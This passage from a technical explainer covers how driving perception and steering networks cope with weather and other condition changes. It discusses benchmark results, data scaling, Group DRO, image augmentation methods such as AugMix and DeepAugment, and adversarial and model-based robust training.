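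The extra training raised YOLOv8's average mAP from 34.2 to 50.2, closing almost three quarters of the gap to SAM3, which scored 56.1. This version of mAP averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so it is stricter than mAP50. YOLOv8's score rose from 27.0 to 59.7 on residential streets in direct sun, and from 16.8 to 45.5 on a foggy highway.

Part of this gain probably has little to do with weather. YOLOv8 had learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the new training also taught it about this car's cameras and these streets. The test images came from the same drives as the training images, and some may have been taken only half a second from a training image. The team also discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5 before scoring. That penalises a detector that is often right but unsure, so YOLOv8 could have gained partly by becoming more confident. A test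 on new streets would better show how much of the improvement carries over.

Automatic labels are also least reliable in the conditions where engineers need them most. SAM3's lowest score, 26.8, was on an unlit highway. If it misses a pedestrian in the dark, the training data labels that part of the image as background, and the detector learns to ignore similar-looking pedestrians. An automatic labeller would need extra information for such scenes, as ACDC's annotators did, perhaps from lidar or neighbouring frames.

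### Which changes of condition do the most harm

Nobody can record all 96 combinations well, so it matters how well training on a few of them prepares a network for the others. Mallak and Maalouf studied this in VISTA, a simulator that turns real recordings into scenes a network can steer through. When the network steers differently from the human driver, VISTA changes the camera view to match the network's steering. This makes the test closed-loop, meaning the network's actions affect what it sees next. In an open-loop test, the network only predicts a path for a fixed recording, and researchers compare it with the path the human took.

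Most of the networks learned from 14 traces, or recorded drives, all with cars on rural roads on dry summer days. The researchers tested them in 15 other environments. Five differed from the training conditions in one factor, seven in two factors, and three in three factors. They ran 100 tests in each environment. A test lasted 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and the car succeeded if no failure stopped the run before the end.

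| Network | One factor changed | Two changed | Three changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| Vision transformer with DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer with CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
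| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

The type of network made a large difference. A convolutional network combines small local patterns, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the image directly. Both succeeded every time in the familiar environment, but the transformer did much better in the others. A simple fully connected network averaged only 36.9%. Giving the transformer the last 16 frames instead of one made it worse. That version succeeded only 61% of the time even in familiar conditions, which also explains why the first change appeared to barely reduce its success rate.

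Pretrained features helped far more. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large networks already trained on huge image collections. Mallak and Maalouf left them unchanged and trained a small transformer to drive using the features they produce for each part of the image. Their training images probably included snow, darkness and city streets, so the system as a whole had probably been exposed to the test conditions even though the driving data lacked them. The pretrained networks also made decisions slower. The plain transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per decision, the DINO version about 40 and the CLIP version about 67. The BLIP-2 version took 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 m.

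The next table shows how much success fell, on average across the networks, when particular factors changed:

| Change | Average fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

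Moving to a city and driving at night together lowered performance slightly less than either change alone, although adding their separate effects would give a drop of about 62%. A change of season combined with nightfall was much worse. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights restore some of the edges that darkness hides, but that can't be the whole explanation, because rain helped in the city too. The BLIP-2 version succeeded 60.6% of the time on dry urban days, 84.8% on dry urban nights and 80.7% on rainy urban days. VISTA's scenes come from real recordings, so the dry urban daytime ones may include harder roads. None of the three environments where a third factor changed was a dry urban day, which also explains why the networks with pretrained features seem to recover there.

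The BLIP-2 version also reached 99.1% on snowy rural roads without training on snow. These short tests mainly measure whether a network can stay on the road, so the result is not evidence that it could choose a safe speed or stop on a slippery surface.

### More drives or more varied drives

The paper reports that going from 5 traces to 14 raised average success by 11.8 percentage points, but it compares 5 spring traces (45.4%) with 14 summer traces (57.2%). A network trained on 5 summer traces scored 52.4%, so the gain from more data in the same season was only 4.8 points. A single autumn trace gave 51.5%, more than the 5 spring traces.

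Mallak and Maalouf conclude that well-chosen difficult data can partly make up for having less data. Their most striking result is that a network trained on 5 snowy winter traces succeeded 97.95% of the time when one factor of the environment changed, compared with 65.5% for the summer network. However, this comparison favors the winter network. In their detailed results, the only environment that differs from a snowy winter day by one factor replaces cars with animals, whereas one change for the summer network could mean driving in a city or in the dark. The overall averages, 50.9% for the winter network and 52.4% for the summer network, are a fairer comparison.

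The researchers also trained the BLIP-2 version in one, two or three environments. The second was a rural summer night and the third was an urban summer day.

| Test environment | Rural day only | Plus rural night | Plus urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day, cars | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban, summer, dry, day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | used in training |
| Urban, summer, dry, day, animals | 63.6% | not reported | 87.5% |
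| Urban, summer, rain, day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Rural, summer, dry, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Adding rural nights raised success on urban days from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the new data contained no cities. It also lowered success on rural nights with animals, which the new data should have helped with. With 100 short tests per environment, differences of several points could be partly chance. The results for the third environment are more convincing, because urban data raised success on all the urban daytime tests by a wide margin. It also lowered success by about one point in the original environment and five in snow.

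### How much more data helps

Car companies have far more data than 14 traces. Naumann and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained camera-based networks on amounts of driving that doubled from 16 hours up to 8,192. They tested them in regions that the training data did not cover, and measured how far the predicted position three seconds ahead was from the human driver's. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the results fit this curve, where h is the number of hours:

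error = 0.543 + 1.358·h^(−0.396)

The first number is the lowest error this network could reach with any amount of similar data. With 8,192 hours of data, the error is about 0.581, only 0.038 above that minimum, and halving the gap would take almost six times as much data. The researchers estimate that cutting the error by another 1% would take 4,000 more hours, and by 5%, 273,000. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit came from the network rather than the data.

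Better predictions did not always lead to better driving. In a closed-loop simulation of two quiet highway scenes, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around 1 km after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the car drifting into unfamiliar situations, a problem that ChauffeurNet's developers countered with synthetic perturbations.

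Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours. Their open-loop error fell in proportion to n^(−0.188), where n is the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

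Waymo's results were more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving and found that closed-loop performance kept improving as computing power, model size and data increased together. But the model received a list of road users and a map instead of camera images, so the results show how well a planner learns from traffic but provide little evidence of how much data a system needs to see through rain.

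Data from the right conditions can be much more valuable than data in general. Zheng and colleagues took two manoeuvres that their model handled badly and added examples of them, while keeping the total at 2 million:

| Manoeuvre | Examples | Average error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | – |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −10% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −33% |
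| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 | – |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −17% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −25% |

For the lane change, replacing less than 1% of the training data cut the error by a third. According to the overall curve, making the whole dataset 4.4 times larger would cut the average error by only about 24%. Replacing a small share of the data may also reduce errors in rare weather where the sensors still record enough, but this experiment did not test that.

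The same team also removed two types of scenario from training. One was steering round an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training examples, the model did worse on this scenario than on similar ones it had seen. With 2 million, it did better on it than on some of those, apparently by combining what it had learned about fast driving and about obstacles. If weather works like this, a car may not need examples of all 96 combinations. Some caution is needed, though, because Mallak and Maalouf found that certain pairs of changes were much worse than others.

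Dimlioglu and colleagues turned the choice of data into a calculation. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the available clips into groups and runs small training experiments to estimate how much each group improves a driving score. It fits a curve to each group:

gain(n) = a·(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added, a is the most the group can contribute, and τ controls how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose snow clips have a = 4 and τ = 200, while city clips have a = 6 and τ = 1,500. The first snow clip adds about 4/200 = 0.02 points and the first city clip about 0.004. MOSAIC would add snow clips until the benefit of one more fell to 0.004, after about 320 clips, and then draw from both groups.

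In the main experiment, the groups were four cities. With 4,000 added clips, MOSAIC scored 84.3 out of 100 against 80.4 for random selection, and needed about 18% as many clips to match random selection's score. A simpler method that chose clips to be as different as possible scored 83.6. Choosing the clips for which the model's predictions were least certain scored 73.5, much worse than random selection.

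MOSAIC assumes that the benefits of different groups simply add up, which may not be true when conditions interact. It also improves only what the test measures, so snow clips will appear almost worthless if nearly all the test clips are dry.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Even a carefully collected dataset will be unbalanced, and engineers can compensate during training by oversampling, which means showing the network rare examples more often than they occur in the data. This has much the same effect as giving each rare example more weight. But if there are only a few snowy frames, the network may memorise them instead of learning about snow.

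Oversampling also fixes the weights in advance, although some conditions are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights as training goes on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[L]

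θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, g for a group such as snowy nights, and E_g[L] for the average loss in that group. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high loss:

q_g ∝ q_g·exp(η·loss_g)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network, giving more influence to groups with larger weights. The step size η controls how quickly the weights change.

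Suppose clear weather and snow start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 1. The new weights are proportional to e^0.1 = 1.105 and e^1 = 2.718, so snow's weight becomes 2.718/3.823, or about 0.71. If the losses stayed the same, the next step would raise it to 0.86. Once the two losses are equal, the weights stop changing.

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets with small, difficult groups. In one, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well on average by looking at the background. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

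| Task | Plain training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points. Equal sampling, which is simpler, achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but made results on the sentence task slightly worse.

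These gains depended on stopping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. A large network can bring the loss close to zero in every group, and then changing the groups' weights makes hardly any difference. With ordinary settings, Group DRO and plain training both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the hair-colour task. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, Group DRO reached 86.7% and plain training only 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

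Group DRO can also concentrate on a group that training can't improve. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high or the network overfits to the errors. Bad weather can cause the same problem when the sensors record too little. Training on night images barely improved the detector that Yu and colleagues tested, so Group DRO might keep adding weight to the darkest scenes and taking it away from conditions where more training would help.

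Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data. Someone has to define those groups and label the examples, and the loss can't be measured for a combination of conditions that has no examples. Researchers have applied the same worst-case idea to individual images by training on the most damaging perturbation of each one.

### The case for even coverage

A developer who doesn't know where a car will drive has to decide how much of each condition to include. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, studied this by looking at every test distribution that is diverse enough and taking the one with the highest expected loss:

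worst risk(f; γ) = max E_q[L], over all q with H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ

f is the model, q is a possible test distribution and u is the uniform distribution, which covers all possible inputs evenly. H is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. The number γ says how far a test may depart from even coverage. Taking the 96 combinations as a simple stand-in for all inputs, even coverage has an entropy of ln 96, or 4.56. A test spread evenly over 24 of them has an entropy of ln 24, or 3.18, so it is allowed if γ is at least 1.39. A test on just one combination needs a γ of 4.56.

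Loukas and colleagues proved that training on the uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee across diverse test distributions, provided that the classifier can reach the same error rate, below 50%, on any training distribution. The earlier example of clear weather and snow shows why. If 98% of the training distribution is clear, a model can get every snowy frame wrong and still average 2% error. If the two conditions have equal shares, a model with the same average error can get at most 4% of snowy frames wrong.

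The theorem assumes that the error rate would be the same either way. In practice, a dataset with more snow is harder, so the average error would probably rise. The theorem doesn't account for the limited number of examples or for what a particular network learns most easily, including the effects of pretraining. It doesn't cover conditions outside the chosen range, and it matters less to a developer who already knows something about the test conditions. "Even" also depends on what one measures, because equal hours from each of 96 combinations are not the same as even coverage of all possible images.

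Covering the inputs evenly doesn't guarantee good results either. If a model has 1% error under even coverage and γ is 0.69, the paper's simplified bound allows up to 30% error on the worst diverse test. This is because a fairly broad test can still give a lot of weight to the few inputs the model gets wrong.

When the data are uneven, Loukas and colleagues estimate how common each training example is and give more weight to the uncommon ones, with a cap so that outliers don't dominate. They trained on photographs from wildlife cameras and tested on photographs from new cameras. Plain training scored 31.0 on a measure that counts every species equally. Simple rebalancing scored 31.5, the best version 35.5, and Group DRO 23.9. On a task that predicts wealth from satellite images, simple rebalancing did not improve results for the worst group. The method depends on a good estimate of how common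 each image is, and for some datasets the estimates were too poor to help.

### Plain training and specialised methods

Group DRO's poor result on the wildlife photographs fits an earlier finding about domain generalisation, the problem of training a model to work in new settings. Researchers had developed many methods for this, often by adding a penalty to the average loss. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under common rules, called DomainBed, and found that careful training on the average loss alone matched the best published results. Earlier comparisons had used different networks and different ways of choosing the final model, so some of the reported progress may have come from those choices.

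Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) later argued, in *Finding lost DG*, that performance in new domains mostly depends on a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommended plain training with limits on complexity, tuned by holding out each training domain in turn and testing on it. With a weather dataset, one round would train the model on clear weather, rain and fog, then test it on snow. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggested that the penalties added to the training objective can raise the training error so much that the model gets worse in both familiar and new domains. It proposed reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error.

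Some newer methods have beaten plain training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue whose meaning reverses in one of the tests. Plain training averaged 52.7% and 13 other methods scored between 53.0% and 54.9%, while the paper's method reached 65.4%. Nearly all the improvement came from the test with the reversed clue. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) also reports gains under DomainBed's rules, using a method that makes the spread of losses similar across domains.

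These benchmarks test image classification, so they are only indirect evidence about driving. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, pretrained features raised average success by 27 to 31 points with plain training on a single environment. Most specialised methods have shown much smaller gains over plain training on DomainBed, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

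## Altering training images: random and worst-case perturbations

Engineers can also keep the training method unchanged and make the data more varied by altering images they already have. Their choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns.

### A cloud around each example

Ordinary training measures the loss only at the n examples in the dataset. Augmentation replaces each example with a small cloud of variants that share its label, and averages the loss over the cloud:

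R̂_aug(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_δ[L(f(T(xᵢ, δ)), yᵢ)]

T is the alteration, such as adding fog. δ is the alteration's random settings, such as the fog's density, and E_δ is the average over those settings. In practice, the software draws a new δ each time it uses an image, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. *mixup* (2017) traces this approach to vicinal risk minimisation, a principle from 2000.

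A linear model shows what the cloud does. Let the model multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, f(x) = w·x, and let the loss be the squared error. Now add random noise ε to the pixels, independent at each one, with mean zero and variance σ². The average loss for one example becomes

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The first term is the original loss. Expanding the square also gives a term proportional to w·ε, which averages to zero because the noise does. The last term is the variance of w·ε, which is the sum of σ²wᵢ² over all pixels. Training with noise is therefore the same as training on the original images with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖².

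If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training images, and the correct output is that brightness, then the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) all fit the data perfectly. Their penalties are σ², 0.5σ² and 181σ². Training with noise therefore favours the second set, which averages the two pixels and is the least disturbed when one of them is wrong.

Bishop (1995) extended this result to neural networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Bishop found that, with squared error, training with noise acts as a penalty on the network's first derivatives, which measure how steeply the output changes with the input. In a linear model, those derivatives are the weights.

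If the software instead adds the same random amount to every pixel, as a change in daylight roughly does, the penalty is σ²(w₁ + w₂ + …)². This penalty is zero when the weights add up to zero, as they do for (1, −1), which measures the difference between two pixels. Fog also adds nearly the same light to neighbouring points, so a model that relies on differences is partly protected against it. Noise, by contrast, penalises (1, −1) four times as much as (0.5, 0.5).

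### When an alteration changes the answer

Augmentation works only if the label is still right afterwards, and adding dense fog to an image can make it wrong. With 50 m of visibility, a camera records almost nothing of a pedestrian 100 m away. If the training data still have a box there, the detector can lower its loss on that box only by predicting pedestrians where they tend to stand, which trains it to produce false alarms in fog.

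Engineers can limit the fog's density or exclude from the loss any objects it hides. Deleting their bounding boxes is riskier, because some of the objects may still be faintly visible and would then count as background.

Changes to colour and geometry need similar care. A hue change that is harmless for a parked car can turn a red traffic light green. Mirroring a road scene reverses the correct steering angle, and rotating it moves every bounding box. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows how swapping colours can turn a picture of one kind of bird into a picture of another.

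### ImageNet-C and its score

Much of this research uses ImageNet-C, a test introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness). The other four are changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that was not in its training data.

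The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = 100 × (E₁,c + … + E₅,c) / (A₁,c + … + A₅,c)

where E and A are the error rates of the network and of AlexNet at each of the five severities. If a network gets 60% of the foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, its corruption error for fog is 75. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and 100 means as bad as AlexNet.

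ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and this difference accounts for much of its lower mCE. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much damage raised each network's error above its error on clean images, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

The fog in ImageNet-C is a rough imitation. The software draws a random cloudy pattern over the picture without using the distance to each object, so a distant car doesn't fade more than a near one.

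### AugMix

AugMix is designed to prepare a network for damage that its training images do not contain. For each training image, the software takes these steps:

1. It picks between one and three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another with random strengths.
2. It does this three times from the same original, which gives three differently altered images.
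3. It averages the three, pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. It blends the result with the original in a random proportion.
5. It repeats the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

If the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original makes up 40% of the final blend, the altered images contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains produces a lot of variety while keeping the result close to the original.

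The network then makes a prediction for the original and for both altered versions. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The loss is

L(p_orig, y) + λ·JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂)

The first part is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second, the consistency loss, is larger when the three predictions disagree, and λ sets how much this matters. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the three predictions,

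JS = ⅓(KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]), where KL[p‖M] = Σ p·ln(p/M)

and the sum runs over the classes. With just two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the pedestrian average 0.6 and give a JS of 0.137. If all three were 0.9, it would be zero. This part doesn't use the label at all, so the altered images affect training only by pulling the predictions together.

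Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of the method adds, using small photographs in ten classes with the same 15 corruptions. The network's error on the corrupted images fell from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0% with random chains of operations alone. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. The variety from the random chains therefore accounted for almost two thirds of the total improvement.

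On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. It also slightly lowered the error on clean images, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since the network has to process three versions of each image instead of one.

### Mixup and DeepAugment

Mixup blends two different training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

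With λ = 0.7, mixup overlays an image of a car and an image of a bus and labels the result 70% car and 30% bus. The software draws λ at random for each pair, and a parameter α controls how strongly the images tend to mix. Mixup encourages the network to change its output gradually between examples. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on modified examples with random perturbations of both the input and the label.

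Mixup's blended labels can be wrong. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the correct label is the input squared. Blending −1 and 1 equally gives an input of 0 with a label of 1, but the correct label is 0. The paper shows that mixup would pull a model away from the true rule even if the model already followed it. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues on small photographs, mixup cut the average error on damaged images from 29.0% to 23.5%, while AugMix cut it to 12.5%. Combining the two was worse than using AugMix alone.

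Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). It passes each image through a network that normally outputs a similar image, such as one built for compression or sharpening. During the pass, it damages the network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting pictures have odd colours, smears and textures, but people can still recognise what they show. The team made one distorted copy of the training set with each of two such networks, then trained on both copies and the originals. A randomly built, untrained network worked about as well for distorting the images.

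The table gives results for a ResNet-50. The mCE for standard training differs from the one in the AugMix paper because the two teams used different code.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 78 | 75 | 66 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 58 | 57 | 54 |

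AugMix barely helped in fog here, though it lowered the fog score from 75 to 67 in the original paper's test. To avoid overlap with ImageNet-C, that paper left out any operation that changes brightness or contrast. A company training a self-driving car has no reason to leave those operations out.

Augmentation also compared well with training on much more data. A larger network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures scored 51.7 (lower is better), while the same kind of network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and no extra pictures, scored 44.5. The Instagram version was still better in fog, scoring 42 against 47.

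Training methods can help less with real damage than with simulated damage. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs that were already blurry. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error from 65% to 45% on simulated blur, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on these photographs. All these scores are now mainly of historical interest because current networks are larger and learn from far more varied pictures.

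### Searching for the worst perturbation

Random alterations prepare a network for typical damage. Adversarial training instead looks for the most harmful alteration of each image and trains on that:

min over w of E[max over δ in Δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y)]

Here w stands for the network's weights, δ is a change to the pixels, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. Usually Δ contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Group DRO uses the same structure but takes the maximum over groups of examples.

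The inner maximum has no formula, so the software searches for it. With a limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255, a typical search goes as follows:

1. Add a random change of up to 4 levels to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening each one would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel one level in the direction that raises the loss.
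4. If a pixel is now more than 4 levels from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times.

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with the original label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this step with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on that image also lowers the worst-case loss. With real networks, the search finds only an approximate maximum.

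Searching for the worst-case perturbation is powerful because many tiny changes can add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear model gives them all weights of the same size, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which here is about 388. A search can choose every sign so that the effects add up, which makes the total about 388 times larger than with random signs. A change too faint for a person to notice can therefore reverse the model's answer, even when random noise of the same strength leaves it unchanged.

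With ten search steps for each training step, adversarial training needs roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. It can also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. In tests on small photographs by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised the average clean error from 5.4% to 17.3%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports a rise from 23.9% to 46.2%. That network came from a project on making adversarial training fast, so a more thorough search might have reduced accuracy less.

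The same network was also worse on most of ImageNet-C. Its mCE was 94.0, and in fog it scored 118, worse than AlexNet. This is probably because the search can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by up to 8 levels. To withstand this, a network has to ignore smaller differences, and in fog an object may show up only as such differences.

### Why tiny pixel changes are a poor model of weather

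Fog changes pixels far more than this kind of adversarial training allows. For example, a dark car might have a brightness of 40 and the fog a brightness of 220. At a distance where 37% of the car's light gets through, Koschmieder's law gives the car's pixels a brightness of 0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × 220, or about 153. That is a change of 113 levels, about 28 times the limit of 4.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem. If every pixel could move by 128 levels, the search could turn any photograph into a uniform grey, and no network can learn from that. Fog changes an image greatly but in a very restricted way, because once the distances in a scene are known, the fog's density and brightness largely determine how each pixel changes. A useful set of perturbations should therefore allow large changes like those weather causes and exclude the rest.

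The size of a pixel change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions on a set of everyday photographs. Detectors tended to retain slightly more of their performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave most edges in place. Impulse noise does great damage even though it changes only a few pixels.

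### Searching a learned model of weather

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, kept the worst-case formula but replaced the small pixel change with a model of how weather alters a picture:

min over w of E[max over δ in Δ of L(f_w(G(x, δ)), y)]

G takes a clear image x and outputs, for example, a snowy version of the same scene. δ is now only two to eight numbers, which control things like how heavy the snow looks. For a few changes, such as rotation, engineers can write an exact formula for G. For weather, the team trained a generative network called MUNIT on a set of clear images and a set of snowy ones. The images needed no labels, and the two sets did not have to show the same places. MUNIT learns to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which it was taken, so G can keep the content and change the conditions.

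Three training methods differ in how they choose δ. The first draws several values at random and trains on all the resulting images. The second also draws several values at random but trains only on the image with the highest loss. The third uses the gradient of the loss to search for a δ that increases it, as pixel-based adversarial training does.

The main test used pictures of traffic signs with weather added by software at levels from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme). G learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier learned from labelled images at level 0. The competing methods had an advantage, because they could train on labelled images from both levels. The table shows accuracy at level 5:

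| Weather | Plain training | Pixel-based adversarial training | Random search over G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The method therefore helped in weather of the same kind as in training but much heavier. At level 3, only a little worse than level 2, its lead in snow was just 1.5 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from G, and little from searching for the worst case. In a second experiment, G could learn from unlabelled images of the same weather as the test images. Averaged over snow, haze and rain, plain training scored 57.3%, training on random draws 72.7%, keeping the hardest draw 73.9%, and following the gradient 74.1%. Random draws alone gave more than nine tenths of the largest gain.

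The published procedure may also weaken random search. It sums the losses over a whole batch of images and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. Hard and easy draws largely cancel out within a batch, so the chosen set is probably only slightly harder than average.

Training G requires pictures of the weather, so a team that has never recorded a blizzard cannot easily train G to simulate one. Robey and colleagues tested whether G could be learned from a different set of images. Training with random draws from a snow model learned from ImageNet pictures raised accuracy on snowy traffic signs from 52.0% to 62.2%. A snow model learned from traffic signs raised it to 74.5%, so the ImageNet model gave a little under half of that gain.

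The team also compared its method with AugMix on part of ImageNet-C, but some of those results look faulty. AugMix scored 1.1% on snow in a test with 50 classes, where random guessing would score 2%. Its score on fog was plausible, and there it did better than the new method, with 29.1% against 24.6%.

### Picking the degradations that hurt steering most

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output a steering angle from one camera image, without needing pictures of bad weather. They altered the training images with nine simple effects: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They assumed that simple effects can approximate complicated ones, so that snow on a lens, for example, is partly blur and partly whitening. An image's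 steering label still fits well when fog is added, because the road bends the same way, but the network learns nothing about slowing down.

A blur of three pixels and a 20% loss of red have no common unit, so the team measured both by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measure passes two sets of images through a trained recognition network and compares the features it computes:

FID = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_AΣ_B)^½)

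μ_A and μ_B are the average features of the two sets, and Σ_A and Σ_B describe how the features vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical sets have an FID of zero, and stronger degradation usually raises it. The researchers then chose a few levels of each effect, placing them closer together where steering accuracy changed quickly with FID. Steering turned out to be most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

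In each round of training, the software tests the current network on every level of each of the nine effects and picks the level of each effect at which the network is least accurate. It then trains the network on the clean dataset plus the nine degraded ones. The search only compares accuracy scores, so it also works for effects that have no usable gradient. At the end, the network trains on clean images alone, and training stops if overall accuracy on clean and degraded images starts to fall.

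The next table shows the average accuracy gain over ordinary training on one driving dataset. The unseen effects were pixelation, JPEG compression, other kinds of blur, and ImageNet-C's simulated snow, frost and fog.

| Method | Clean | One effect | Combined effects | Unseen effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels of every effect | −0.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| AugMix | −5.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 8.9% |
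| Worst levels only | 0.9% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 9.1% |
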